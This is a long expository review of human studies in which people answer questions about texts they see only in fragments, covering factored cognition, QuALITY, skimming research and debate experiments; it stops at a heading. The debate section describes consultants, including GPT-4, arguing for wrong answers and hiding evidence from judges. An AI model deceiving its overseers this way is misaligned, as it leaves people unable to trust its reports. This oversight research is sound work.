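# Human studies of answering questions about texts seen only in fragments

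## What it means to answer about a text seen only in part

Researchers in crowdsourcing, language processing and AI safety have run experiments in which people answer questions about a text they have not read in full. For example, an experimenter might cut a 5,000-word story into ten pieces of about 500 words and give each piece to a different person, who reads it and writes a few lines of notes. An eleventh person, who has read none of the story, gets the ten notes and a multiple-choice question about why the older sister sold the house. The answer might depend on a letter from a bank in the second piece and a remark at a funeral in the ninth. The person with the second piece cannot tell that the letter matters and may leave it out. The person with the ninth finds that the remark makes little sense without the letter. The eleventh person can work out the answer only if the notes include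 both details and she sees that they are connected.

A decomposition scheme splits a question into smaller tasks in this way, gives each to a separate worker and combines the answers. The ten readers are the subworkers, who each do one task and see only the material supplied for it. The eleventh person is the combiner, who turns their answers into one final answer. Some schemes use a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, instead of a person to combine the answers. To know how well the scheme has done, the experimenter also needs full readers, who read all 5,000 words and answer the same question.

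The scheme is wasteful for a short story, which one person could read in full in under half an hour. It makes more sense when the material is too long for one person. Verroios and Bernstein (2014), in *Context Trees*, had novels and films in mind. They noted that crowdsourcing works by isolating small, independent problems, but the parts of a story are not independent, since a minor detail near the beginning can become a major plot point at the climax.

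The general problem is called factored cognition. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, introduces it on its project page, *Factored Cognition*, with a thought experiment. Someone with a computer and fifteen minutes can look up facts and weigh considerations, but cannot learn an unfamiliar field of physics. Suppose she can also hand out up to a hundred tasks to copies of herself, each of whom has fifteen minutes and can delegate in the same way. The question is which problems this tree of assistants could solve, and which it could not solve however large it grew. Ought's 2020 report *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders and colleagues, puts the question in a form that an experiment can address by asking under what conditions a group of people can do complex cognitive work if each of them has only minimal context.

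Early attempts showed mainly how much time such work takes. Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions with seven to ten participants each, nearly all of them on reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. Participants saw one workspace at a time, a screen with a single question, and could answer it or pose subquestions for others. In most sessions they had 90 seconds per workspace. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes needed at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few of those they attempted. Ought expected its participants to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, but warned that the sessions were exploratory and had probably not reached the central difficulty of the problem.

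### Why people, and why a hidden text

Ought was ultimately interested in machines but began with people, partly out of necessity. *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a 2019 talk from Ought, explains that people took every role because machine learning could not yet answer complex questions in natural language. That soon changed, and by September 2022 the project page listed a software library for building programs from many small calls to language models.

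A second reason, which does not depend on what machines can do, is that some proposals for supervising AI systems leave the final decision to a person. The proposal that *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) discusses most is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. Whether debate produces true answers depends on how well people reason about arguments they cannot check in full, and on which biases mislead them. Irving and Askell therefore proposed experiments with human debaters as well as a human judge, which social scientists could run without any machine learning.

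The schemes are meant for questions to which nobody has a trusted answer, but experimenters need a trusted answer to tell whether the group got it right. Irving and Askell's solution was to start with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. An easy way to get such questions is to use a text that some participants have read and others have not. The answer that the full readers agree on becomes the answer key. Withholding part of the text creates the difference in knowledge, which the experimenter can adjust by removing anything from one paragraph to a whole book.

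Hiding a text from the judge is more convenient than the alternatives. Irving and Askell considered hiring specialists in physics or law to argue before a layperson, but specialists are expensive, and their agreement only approximates the truth. In an informal trial on a question in theoretical computer science, even the layperson who sat in on the debate misunderstood the question and so mistook the liar for the honest debater. Irving and Askell also built a game in which both debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge sees only a single pixel from each debater. The correct answer is beyond dispute, but the task resembles little that anyone needs done. A hidden text falls between the two, because any literate adult can become the expert by reading it, and the questions concern motives, opinions and causes.

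A text also gives the less informed person something to check, because a quotation either occurs in it or does not. Irving and Askell point out that a debate over a coin flip that only the debaters have seen is useless, since the judge has nothing to check. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes an experiment that relied on checkable quotations. A judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album while reading at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The experts could lie about anything except the quotations and where they appeared in the review.

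The answer key records what careful readers agree on, but readers of an ironic or ambiguous passage may not agree. Experimenters therefore discard doubtful questions, so their results concern questions with fairly clear answers. The key is also of no use if participants can guess the answers or already know the text, which is one reason to measure how well people answer without seeing any of it.

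### Six limits

"Seeing only part of a text" covers several different handicaps. The experiments impose six.

| Limit | What the person receives | What the person lacks |
|---|---|---|
| No text | The question and any answer options | The whole text |
| Timed access | The whole text, for a fixed number of seconds or minutes | Time |
| Chosen excerpts | Passages that someone selected because they bear on the question | The choice of where to look, and the context around each passage |
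| One chunk | A continuous part of the text, cut without regard to the question | The choice of where to look, and the rest of the text |
| Relayed messages | Summaries, notes or answers by other workers, in place of the text | The original wording |
| One step of an argument | One claim and the reasons or quotations offered directly for it | The other steps, and all of the text that the step does not quote |

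A reader with timed access to a text and a reader given chosen excerpts can end up seeing the same few hundred words, but only the first decides where to look. In *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), participants had 40 seconds with an article, during which they could search for a name from the question, and 5 more seconds to answer. A reader with timed access may fail because the answer is spread over many pages or phrased in words she did not think to search for. When someone given excerpts fails, the fault may lie with whoever chose them.

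A short time limit also restricts thinking as well as reading. Ought noticed that the frantic pace of its 90-second workspaces seemed to make problems harder than necessary. It came to prefer a limit on characters, for example 400 in and out of each workspace, which restricts how much a person sees but leaves her time to think about it. A poor score under a time limit is therefore weak evidence about what the same person could do with a small piece of text and no time limit.

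Readers can infer that an excerpt probably matters because someone picked it, but they can't infer this about a chunk. Verroios and Bernstein divided a 4,193-word story at paragraph breaks into 29 pieces averaging 145 words, and most pieces of a story have little bearing on any given question. They give the example of a gunfight, which may be the key scene of a political film or one of many interchangeable scenes in a war film. A reader who sees only that scene can't tell which. However, a chunk keeps each sentence together with its neighbours, while an excerpt may not. An accurate quotation can therefore mislead. In Ought's trial with film reviews, the word "kids" suggested high-school students, but the reviewer meant immature adults.

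A relayed message can cover the whole text, unlike a chunk or a set of excerpts, but someone else has already chosen what to include. The recipient cannot check the original and inherits any mistakes the writer made. To separate inherited mistakes from new ones, an experimenter can vary the input, as Li, Manns and colleagues (2019) did in *Dropping the Baton* by giving workers either the real output of earlier workers or a gold-standard version of it.

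When a person sees only one step of an argument, the task is different. Under the other limits, a person is usually trying to find the answer. In this case somebody else has already proposed an answer and argued for it, and the person judges whether one step of the argument holds. Judging a claim this way, with different people each checking one step, is called factored evaluation. Ought contrasted it with factored generation, in which the group produces the answer itself. For example, a participant in generation might have to list all the nouns in a sentence, while a participant in evaluation would say whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to that request. Ought switched from generation to evaluation in March 2019, partly because checking is often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku, and partly because generating answers to interesting questions required extremely large trees of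 subquestions.

A judge of one step may also work under other limits. She reads chosen excerpts if the step rests on quotations, and relayed messages if it rests on subclaims that another person wrote. Unlike readers under the other limits, she doesn't need to know whether the subclaims are true, only whether the conclusion would follow if they were. Other schemes mix limits too. In the opening example, each subworker has one chunk and the combiner has relayed messages. A wrong final answer could therefore come from a detail that a subworker left out or from one that the combiner overlooked, and the final score alone doesn't show which.

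### Floor, ceiling and the share of the gap recovered

Suppose readers under some limit answer half of a set of questions correctly. Whether this is a good result depends on two other numbers.

The question-only floor is the accuracy that people reach from the question and answer options without any of the text. Random guessing among four options yields 25% on average. The floor can be higher because people know things about the world and can spot badly written wrong options. But when Ought's participants saw only a claim about a film review and had to call it true or false, they were right for 20 of 51 claims, which is no better than guessing.

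The other number is the accuracy of full readers, which sets a practical ceiling. It is usually below 100%, since even careful readers make mistakes and some questions have more than one defensible answer. In Pang and colleagues' data it was 93.5%, based on a majority vote of three people per question. A vote tends to be more accurate than a single reader, so this ceiling is a little high for a subworker who answers alone.

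The distance between floor and ceiling is what the text adds, and the share of the gap recovered is the part of this distance that people still cover under a limit:

share of the gap recovered = (accuracy under the limit − floor) ÷ (full-reader accuracy − floor)

In an invented example, people with no text get 25% of the questions right, people with excerpts get 50% and people with the full text get 90%. The excerpts give their readers (50 − 25) ÷ (90 − 25), or about 38%, of the benefit of reading everything. If people with no text got 40% instead, that share would be 10/50, or 20%. So an experimenter who assumes the 25% figure without measuring it can nearly double the apparent benefit of the excerpts.

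The papers do not use this measure, which is calculated from their figures. It is useful for comparing experiments whose questions differ in difficulty and in the number of answer options, but all three accuracies must come from the same questions or closely similar ones. It is also less reliable when the gap is small. On a test of 50 questions, two more correct answers add 4 percentage points, which is about 6% of a 65-point gap and 40% of a 10-point gap. The share can be negative if misleading excerpts make people less accurate than they would be if they guessed with no text.

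Some experiments do not measure accuracy. Verroios and Bernstein asked workers to rate the importance of each scene from 1 to 7. No rating is simply correct, so the natural comparison is between the ratings of people who saw part of the text and those of people who saw all of it.

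## Readers with less than a minute, or no text at all

### Answering without the passage

Much of the evidence on how well people answer questions without seeing the text comes from a dispute over the SAT, whose reading section gives candidates a passage followed by several multiple-choice questions. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave college undergraduates the questions without the passages, and the students still scored well above chance. Students with higher verbal SAT scores tended to do better on this version too, and the questions that candidates normally find difficult tended to remain difficult. Katz and colleagues concluded that the reading task depends substantially on factors unrelated to reading comprehension.

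Freedle and Kostin (1994), in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?*, argued against this conclusion. Katz's group replied in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, citing the high correlation they had found between scores with and without the passages. That correlation seems weaker evidence than they thought. A student with a large vocabulary and a good sense of how authors argue will do better under both conditions, so the two sets of scores would be correlated even if reading the passages helped a great deal. The dispute was about what the SAT measures, but both sides accepted that people can often beat chance without the text, which is what matters for experiments with hidden texts.

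When the SAT was about to change, Powers and Wilson (1993) repeated the exercise with questions from the revised test in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*. According to Education Week (1994), they gave the questions without passages to 350 high-school juniors and compared the results with those of 10,000 students who had taken the test with passages in trials. The juniors did better than chance but worse than the other students, and on some questions the gap was as large as 21 percentage points. If that was the largest gap on any question, the passages helped surprisingly little, although the two groups were made up of different students tested on different occasions. A later study, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, used two parallel forms of the revised test, each with and without passages. Scores without passages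 were again much better than chance, and more than 60% of the questions counted as flawed in the item analysis.

General verbal ability evidently helps people answer without the passage, since their scores follow their verbal SAT scores. The other questions about the same passage also help, as Freedle and Kostin (1996) examine in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*. In an invented example, one question is why the composer left Vienna, and the next is what the author admires in her late quartets. A candidate who reads both knows that the passage is about a composer and that the author likes her work, which may be enough to answer a third question about the author's tone. A subworker who receives one isolated question would not get this help, so SAT scores without the passage probably overstate how well she would do with no text.

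The floor also varies with the questions. SAT candidates clearly beat chance on questions that professionals had carefully written, but Ought's participants, who judged bare claims about film reviews, did not. Nobody measured a human floor for QuALITY, Pang and colleagues' set of questions about long texts. The nearest substitute is a language model of the time, which they trained on similar questions and then tested on the questions and options alone. It got 43.3% right. A trained model may pick up patterns in the wording of the options that people would miss, but the result is a reason to doubt that the human floor is as low as 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

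### Forty seconds with the article

Pang and colleagues wanted questions that would test whether language models understood long documents, and they used people with little time to read to identify the easy ones. They collected 381 articles, mostly science fiction stories, with some magazine journalism and other nonfiction. The average article has 5,159 tokens (words and punctuation marks), which they estimated would take 25 minutes to read. They hired 22 freelance writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each article in full, and each wrote ten questions about it with four answer options apiece.

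The writers earned a $1.20 bonus for each question that people who read the whole text could answer and most hurried readers could not. They also received feedback between rounds on how their questions had done. So skilled writers were paid to make the questions hard to answer by skimming, and people who simply wanted to know something about a story might ask easier ones.

Five workers then answered each question under a time limit. Pang and colleagues recruited them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, using a reading test that 45 of 148 applicants passed. A worker could study the question and its four options for as long as she liked before pressing a button to see the article. She then had 40 seconds to skim and search it. After that the article disappeared, and if she had not chosen an answer within 5 more seconds, the question counted as wrong. At a typical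 reading speed of 225 words a minute, a person can read 150 words in 40 seconds, or about 3% of the average article.

The procedure did not include a guess before the worker pressed the button. If it had, the same five people would have provided the missing baseline for guessing with almost no extra effort.

Workers answered these questions in batches of ten, each question from a different article, which kept them from getting hints from the other questions. One question in each batch was a catch question that Pang and colleagues wrote to check that workers were trying. It might ask who spoke a certain line, which a worker could answer with one search for the line.

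Workers in other sessions had no time limit. They read an article carefully and answered all twenty questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes. They also said whether each question had a single best answer. Pang and colleagues kept a question if a majority agreed on the answer and a majority found it clear, which left 6,737 of 7,620 questions. They labelled a remaining question "hard" if at most two of the five hurried workers had got it right. This gave 3,360 hard questions, almost exactly half of those kept.

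The ceiling of 93.5% comes from a sample of 367 questions answered by new readers who had read the full text. Their majority vote was right on 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. Individual readers in the main data collection did nearly as well, matching the answer key 91.2% of the time, although their own votes had helped to set that key.

Pang and colleagues' workers, answering in a hurry, got 48.2% of the nine ordinary questions in each batch right. Their pay is consistent with this figure, even though the first of the six rounds paid slightly less per correct answer. They earned $0.20 for each correct answer and an average bonus of $1.03 per batch, which implies about 5.2 correct answers out of ten. One of the ten was the catch question, which they got right 83.8% of the time, so they got about 4.3 of the other nine right, or 48%.

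Hurried readers scored 48.2%, and careful readers of the full article scored 93.5%. If people would score 25% without the text, hurried readers achieved (48.2 − 25) ÷ (93.5 − 25), or about 34%, of the gain that careful readers did. If people would score 40% without the text, that share falls to 15%. The missing no-text score affects this estimate more than any other uncertainty in the data.

The average also covers a large rise in accuracy, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last. Pang and colleagues think the workers found better ways of searching, which is plausible, especially since the writers were learning to make questions harder at the same time. But Pang and colleagues also dismissed 11 workers for low accuracy in the untimed sessions, most of them after the first or second round, which left a somewhat better group for the later rounds and may explain some of the rise.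 Either way, a single session with inexperienced people would have suggested that readers can do much less in 40 seconds.

### How much the "hard" label tells

Five answers are few, and luck has a good deal of influence on which questions most of the five get wrong. Suppose that each worker has the same chance of answering a certain question correctly, and that their answers are independent. The chance that at most two of five are right is then

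(1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴ + 10p²(1 − p)³

where p is the accuracy of a single hurried worker on that question.

| Accuracy of one hurried worker | Chance that the question gets the "hard" label |
|---|---|
| 25% (pure guessing among four options) | 90% |
| 40% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 32% |
| 80% | 6% |

A question that readers can only guess at in 40 seconds still has a one in ten chance of being labeled easy, because three or more guesses happen to be right. A question that hurried readers answer with 60% accuracy is labeled hard almost a third of the time. A question of middling difficulty is equally likely to get either label.

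If every question had been equally difficult, with the overall accuracy of 48.2%, about 53% would have been labelled hard. In fact 49.9% were, so the even split is no evidence that the two groups differ. However, full readers, who had no part in assigning the label, got 89.1% of the hard questions right and 97.0% of the easy ones. Questions labelled hard are therefore harder on average, but the label is an unreliable guide to any single question. It also depends on the date, since a question of average difficulty would have had a 69% chance of being labelled hard in the first round, when workers were inexperienced, and a 35% chance in the last.

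By definition, the original five workers averaged 40% or less on each hard question. Five new workers with the same 40 seconds would probably do better, since some questions were labeled hard because the original workers were unlucky. If an experimenter gives people help with these questions and they score 45%, part of the apparent improvement would have occurred without the help. Instead of using the old score as the baseline, a new experiment should therefore test a new unaided group on the same questions.

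### Whether a failed skim means scattered evidence

Pang and colleagues infer from the failures that skimming and simple search are not enough, and that answering the questions requires understanding the whole text. The first claim follows from their results, at least for readers given 40 seconds. The second does not follow directly, and it matters for decomposition schemes. If the evidence for a hard question is scattered over the article, no subworker with only one piece can answer it. But if the evidence is in one paragraph that hurried readers fail to find or understand, a subworker who gets that paragraph and has time to think might do well.

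Pang and colleagues asked their full readers, after each question, how much of the article one needs to answer it: a sentence or two, at least a long paragraph or two, at least a third, or most or all of it. The last two options made up 26.1% of the ratings for hard questions and 21.7% for easy ones, a small difference in the expected direction. For both groups, most ratings put the need below a third of the article, and more than half were "at least a long paragraph or two".

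These ratings are very noisy. The median Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.71 for the answers to the questions but only 0.12 for the amount of text needed. Random disagreement and noise in the hard label both tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are, so the true difference may be larger than 4 points. Still, the ratings give little support to the idea that skimmers get questions wrong mainly because the evidence is scattered.

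*L-Eval* (2023), a later collection of tests for long texts, reused 202 of the QuALITY questions and corrected errors in them. It reports that extracting paragraphs is enough to solve most QuALITY questions, so its compilers added some that need the whole story, such as how many sentences it contains. Answering that question requires every line of the text but no understanding of it, so the amount of text a question needs is a different property from its difficulty.

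Pang and colleagues, however, concluded that the questions require reasoning over the full passage. They gave language models of the time only about 300 words of each article, choosing the sentences that best matched the correct answer. The best result was 78.3%, some 15 points below human accuracy. But the shortfall could be due to the excerpts, since matching sentences one by one is a crude way to choose them, or to the models, which were much worse than people at reading comprehension.

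Hurried readers can fail for reasons other than scattered evidence. One hard question is why the Volplas, creatures in one of the stories, had a limited vocabulary when the narrator took a few of them into a valley. The explanation may well be in a single scene, and a search for "valley" may find it. But the reader must then choose between four sensible explanations in the seconds that remain, such as that the creatures had not lived long enough to learn much English, or that they were meeting things they had never seen in the laboratory. Other questions contain no useful search term. In "Which word least describes McGill?", the name may occur on every page, and no sentence is likely to state the answer.

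The form of the question had little effect on difficulty. About half of the "who" questions were hard, and so were about half of the "why" questions, though one would expect names to be easier to find than motives. The type of text made more difference. Of the questions about fiction, 55% were hard, compared with 40% for magazine articles and 26% for the remaining nonfiction. Perhaps journalists state their points in sentences that a searcher can find, while fiction writers leave more for the reader to infer. Length could also explain the difference, since the magazine articles tended to be shorter.

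A record of what each worker searched for would help to separate these explanations. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) describes such a record for 500 questions about a collection of documents. People had to find evidence through a keyword search engine, and the software logged the time of each page view and scroll. An analyst can use this log to distinguish a person who never reached the right page from one who read it and still answered wrongly.

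### What skimmers take in

The workers in Pang and colleagues' experiment knew the question before they saw the text, but in many schemes a subworker does not. She might have to take notes on a long document for a combiner whose questions come later, and if time is short she will skim. Psychologists have tested what people retain when they skim a text without knowing what they will be asked.

*Text Skimming* (Duggan and Payne, 2009) reviewed earlier experiments and found little sign that skimmers pick out the important parts. Masson ran the four most extensive ones in 1982, using texts of 400 to 1,000 words. As people read faster, their memory for important statements, unimportant statements and inferences declined by roughly equal amounts. Duggan and Payne suspected that such short texts left little room for choosing what to read, and that the usual comparison between fast and normal reading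 was the wrong one. Someone short of time cannot read everything normally, so they compared skimming the whole text with reading part of it normally.

In their first experiment, 32 students each read two popular science articles of a little over 3,000 words, divided into 11 pages with headings. Each student could move freely through all the pages of one article, but saw only the first or second half of the other and read straight through it. Students had a little over five minutes for each article, enough to read about 1,200 words at 225 words a minute. The text then disappeared, and they judged 54 statements about the whole article as true or false.

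Duggan and Payne scored the answers with d′, which is 0 for someone who cannot tell true statements from false ones and rises as they accept more true statements and fewer false ones. For important statements, d′ was 1.67 after skimming and 1.13 after reading half the text. Skimmers accepted 83% of the true important statements, while readers of half the text accepted 67%, and both accepted a little under 30% of the false ones. Skimming had no reliable advantage for unimportant details or inferences.

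The test covered the whole article, so about half of the statements were about pages that the half-text readers had never seen. The result therefore does not show that a person who reads one chunk understands that chunk worse than a skimmer does. In a decomposition scheme, someone else would have read the missing pages.

In the later experiments, Duggan and Payne changed what they compared skimming with and how easily readers could move between pages. The table gives d′ for important statements only.

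| What the comparison readers saw | Skimming | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| First or second half of the article | 1.67 | 1.13 |
| First half of every paragraph | 1.42 | 1.27 |
| Second half of every paragraph | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| Half the topics, on a website with few links | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| Half the topics, on a website with more links | 1.44 | 1.05 |

People who saw only the first half of every paragraph, or only the second, did not do reliably worse than people who chose what to read. So the benefit of skimming seems to come mostly from sampling the whole text rather than from choosing well. On the website with few links, where readers had to go up and down a menu to change pages, skimming no longer had an advantage.

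Eye tracking showed that the skimmers spent more time on early pages, the tops of pages and the first halves of paragraphs. Duggan and Payne explain this by satisficing, meaning that a reader stays with a paragraph while she is learning enough from it and jumps to the next when her rate of learning drops below some threshold. In *Skim reading by satisficing*, a later analysis of the same eye movements, they concluded that readers directed their attention to the most important information and remembered more as a result. This suggests better judgement by skimmers than the half-paragraph comparison does. The two findings are compatible if readers choose somewhat better than at random but gain only a little by it.

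Readers also adapt when they have to divide their time among several texts. Wilkinson, Reader and Payne (2012), in *Adaptive browsing*, found that people with less time spent more of it on the easier texts, and that people with more demanding learning goals shifted towards the harder ones.

In two of the four experiments, people were more inclined to call a statement true after skimming, whether or not it was true. In the first, skimmers accepted 40% of the false statements about minor details, compared with 32% for people who had read half the text. Skimmers may find any plausible statement familiar because they have seen a little of everything. If so, they would be more useful to a combiner for reporting what a text is about than for confirming that it contains a particular detail.

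These were tests of memory, since the text was gone when the statements appeared. In a similar experiment in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), 100 people had three minutes with a document and then answered ten multiple-choice questions from memory. Pang and colleagues' workers had to keep what they found in memory for only five seconds, so most of their errors came from failing to find or understand something.

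### Limits of minutes

Forty seconds is an extreme limit, and a subworker in a real scheme would probably have several minutes. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) tested people under roughly those conditions, with much longer texts. Its 503 multiple-choice questions concern documents with a median length of 54,000 words, about four hours of reading. Ninety-seven students and graduates wrote questions about documents they had read or used themselves, and 24 reviewers with suitable backgrounds tried to answer them. The reviewers could search the files and got 53.7% right.

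The 53.7% accuracy partly reflects how long reviewers chose to try. Bai and colleagues describe it as accuracy under a 15-minute limit, but reviewers did not have to stop at 15 minutes. After that they were allowed to answer "I don't know", which they did for 8% of the questions. Most answers came much sooner. For questions about several documents, the median time was 6.1 minutes and accuracy was only 36%, so many reviewers gave a wrong answer with plenty of time left. They earned a flat 25 yuan per question, subject to random checks, so they had little reason to keep reading.

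The reviewers' accuracy also reflects how Bai and colleagues chose the questions. If a reviewer answered correctly within three minutes, the question went back to its writer for revision. Reviewers rejected only 7% of submissions for being too easy, and counting those as successes would raise accuracy by about three points. An earlier filter, which returned any question that three language models all answered correctly, may have removed more of the questions that people find easy. The division into easy and hard is even less informative. Reviewers scored 100% on the easy questions and 25.1% on the hard ones, but much of that gap follows from the definition, since a question could count as hard only if the reviewer had failed to solve it within ten minutes.

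The differences between tasks are more useful, though each rests on a few dozen questions at most. Reviewers did best on records of long conversations (79%) and worst on questions that draw on several academic papers or several government reports (22% for each). Accuracy was higher for texts over 128,000 words (53.7%) than for texts under 32,000 (47.2%), although the mix of tasks also differed between these groups.

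In one task, reviewers had to put minor events from a novel in order, so the evidence was necessarily spread over the book. The novels had a median length of 96,000 words. Reviewers got 75% of these questions right in a median time of 9.4 minutes, presumably because they could search for each event and compare the places where it occurred. They got 47% of general questions about novels right. The two groups contain only 20 and 30 questions, but the results suggest that hurried readers can cope with scattered evidence if they know what to search for.

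*LongBench Pro* (2026) classifies its 1,500 samples by whether they depend on all or only part of the text, and separately grades their difficulty by how well language models do on them. The difficulty grades therefore don't measure how well people would do.

A combiner would also need to know whether a person found the answer or guessed, and multiple-choice tests don't show this. Pang and colleagues told their workers to make an educated guess if they were unsure, and Bai and colleagues' reviewers answered about 38% of the questions wrong. People behave differently when they have no options to choose from and are allowed to leave a question blank. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), four native Korean speakers had up to 30 minutes per question to find answers on the open web. Out of 60 questions, they answered 9 correctly and 7 incorrectly, and left 44 blank. They were right on 56% of the questions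 they answered, but on only 15% of all the questions. The sample is small, and searching the web is a different task from searching one document. A combiner who receives a blank can send the question to someone else, but can't tell a wrong guess from an answer that the subworker found in the text.

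## Readers who see only passages chosen by someone else

The conclusions a reader can draw from excerpts depend on the motive of the person who chose them. If the excerpts contain no evidence against an answer, the full text may contain none either, or that person may have left it out.

In an invented example, a reader wants to know whether a character in a story is lying, and at first thinks it equally likely that he is or isn't. If he is lying, one sentence in the story gives him away. No such sentence appears in her excerpts. The probability that he is honest is then

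1 ÷ (2 − d)

where d is the chance that the sentence would have reached her if it existed. A neutral assistant who finds and passes on such sentences 80% of the time gives d = 0.8, so the absence of the sentence raises the probability of honesty from 50% to 83%. An advocate whose job is to defend the character would never pass the sentence on. In that case d = 0, and its absence tells her nothing. If a second advocate is trying to prove that the character is lying, d depends on how well that advocate searches. At 80%, the reader is back at 83%.

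Two biased selectors can therefore be as informative as a neutral one, provided that they want opposite things and are good at finding evidence.

### Extracts with no side to defend

Morris, Kasper and Adams (1992), in *The Effects and Limitations of Automated Text Condensing on Reading Comprehension Performance*, tested whether people could answer comprehension questions from extracts made by a computer program, which did not select text to support a particular answer. They concluded that a relatively simple algorithm can produce extracts from which people perform as if they had read the original.

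This is encouraging for decomposition schemes, but equal scores are only impressive if reading the text makes a large difference to the score, and the SAT studies showed that it may not. Suppose people score 45% with no text and 65% with all of it. An extract that gives them 80% of the benefit of reading would raise their score to 61%, and a small experiment could easily miss the four-point difference from 65%. If people instead scored 25% with no text and 90% with all of it, the same extract would leave them 13 points short.

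A selector who knows the question can choose more relevant passages than one who has to guess what will matter. However, a selector who also knows the right answer may give it away through the choice of passages, even without taking a side. An experiment with such a selector would overstate how well the scheme works on questions nobody has answered yet.

### Evidence for one answer

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) built programs that take a passage, a question and one of the possible answers. Each program picks the sentences that would make a question-answering model most confident in that answer if it saw only those sentences. The chosen sentences also made the answer more plausible to people. Using sentences the programs had selected, people could answer questions correctly from only about 20% of the passage.

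The same method finds the strongest sentences for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. A reader can still learn from an advocate's selection, because it should be close to the best case for the advocate's answer. If that case is weak, the answer is probably wrong, but if it is strong, she still doesn't know whether a different answer has a stronger one.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, measured how well people answer questions about a story when they see only passages of it that someone else chose. They used science fiction stories and questions from QuALITY, with two answer options instead of four. In an arrangement they call consultancy, a consultant who had read the story tried to persuade a judge who had not. The consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. In each round the consultant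 could write 1,500 characters, of which up to 500 could be quotations that software had checked against the story. The judge could reply with questions and decided when to stop.

Judges chose the right answer in 74% of 96 consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived them 40% of the time. If consultants argued for the right and wrong answers equally often, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer.

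The main problem was that judges never saw key evidence. In 52% of consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment, the judge had failed to get it out of a dishonest consultant. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar experiment with language models as consultants, and the figure was 74%. They observe that when a judge asks for contrary evidence and gets none, it is very hard for her to tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

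Michael and colleagues' participants met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong, and worked out some countermeasures. One was to ask a consultant for evidence that disproved the other answer. If asked for evidence supporting it, he could say there was none, but a request for evidence against it left less room for that excuse. Judges also learned to ask for the text around a quotation, or for passages from parts of the story that the consultant had not mentioned, even parts picked at random. Such requests gave judges some control over which passages they saw. But consultants were learning too, and dishonest ones were advised to appear cooperative when the judge grew suspicious.

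When the consultant was GPT-4, a language model from 2023, judges were right more often if it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than if it argued for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could be sure of the answer once they caught the model in a clumsy lie, but always had some doubt about a consultant they had not caught. Judges can therefore learn a lot from an incompetent advocate, but this result doesn't show how well they would do with a skilled one.

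### Snippets and arguments from both sides

A second advocate could supply what the first leaves out. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this with QuALITY stories and separated the effect of the advocates' quotations from that of their arguments.

They hired 14 freelance writers, who read each story in full. For each question, a writer argued for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, using an argument of up to 500 characters and one to three snippets, passages of up to 250 characters copied from the story. Each time a judge picked the answer a writer had argued for, the writer earned $0.10 if it was correct and $0.50 if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to argue for. The writers worked independently and did not reply to each other's arguments.

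The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk who had scored above 90% on a reading test. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer. In one condition they then saw only the full passage. In another they also saw the snippets for both answers, and could click on a snippet to jump to its place in the story. In the third they saw the arguments as well. When the time was up everything disappeared, and they had 30 more seconds to choose. Each worker took part in all three conditions, but never judged the same question in more than one.

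The wrong option in each pair had qualified in one of two ways, or in both. Either at least three of the five hurried readers in the QuALITY data had picked it, or most full readers had named it as the best distractor. Parrish and colleagues give exact accuracies for each group of questions:

| How the wrong option qualified | Passage only | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
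|---|---|---|---|
| Both ways (about half the questions) | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points, though Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. If full readers would get about 90% of these questions right, the snippets closed about a quarter of the gap between hurried and full reading for the largest group. The median worker took 69 seconds with the passage alone, 54 seconds with snippets and 57 seconds with snippets and arguments.

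The 90-second limit is unlikely to explain why the arguments didn't help. Parrish and colleagues had tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds with a smaller group of judges and found almost no difference in accuracy. The small gain from extra time came mostly when judges had only the passage. A lack of reading time can't quite be ruled out, though, because workers earned the same for a correct answer however long they took, so they had a reason to hurry even when they had more time.

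Distrust is another possible explanation. Of 91 workers who answered a survey, 51 said they had used the arguments, and 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading. The two groups were about equally accurate, which would make sense if the arguments misled people as often as they helped. But workers who said they had read the snippets were more accurate than those who had not.

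When workers saw arguments, they also chose an answer 4.2 points more often for each additional snippet supporting it, and 1.2 points more often for every ten additional words of argument. The correct and incorrect arguments did not differ significantly in length, so preferring longer ones could not help workers find the right answer.

### Counter-arguments and more time

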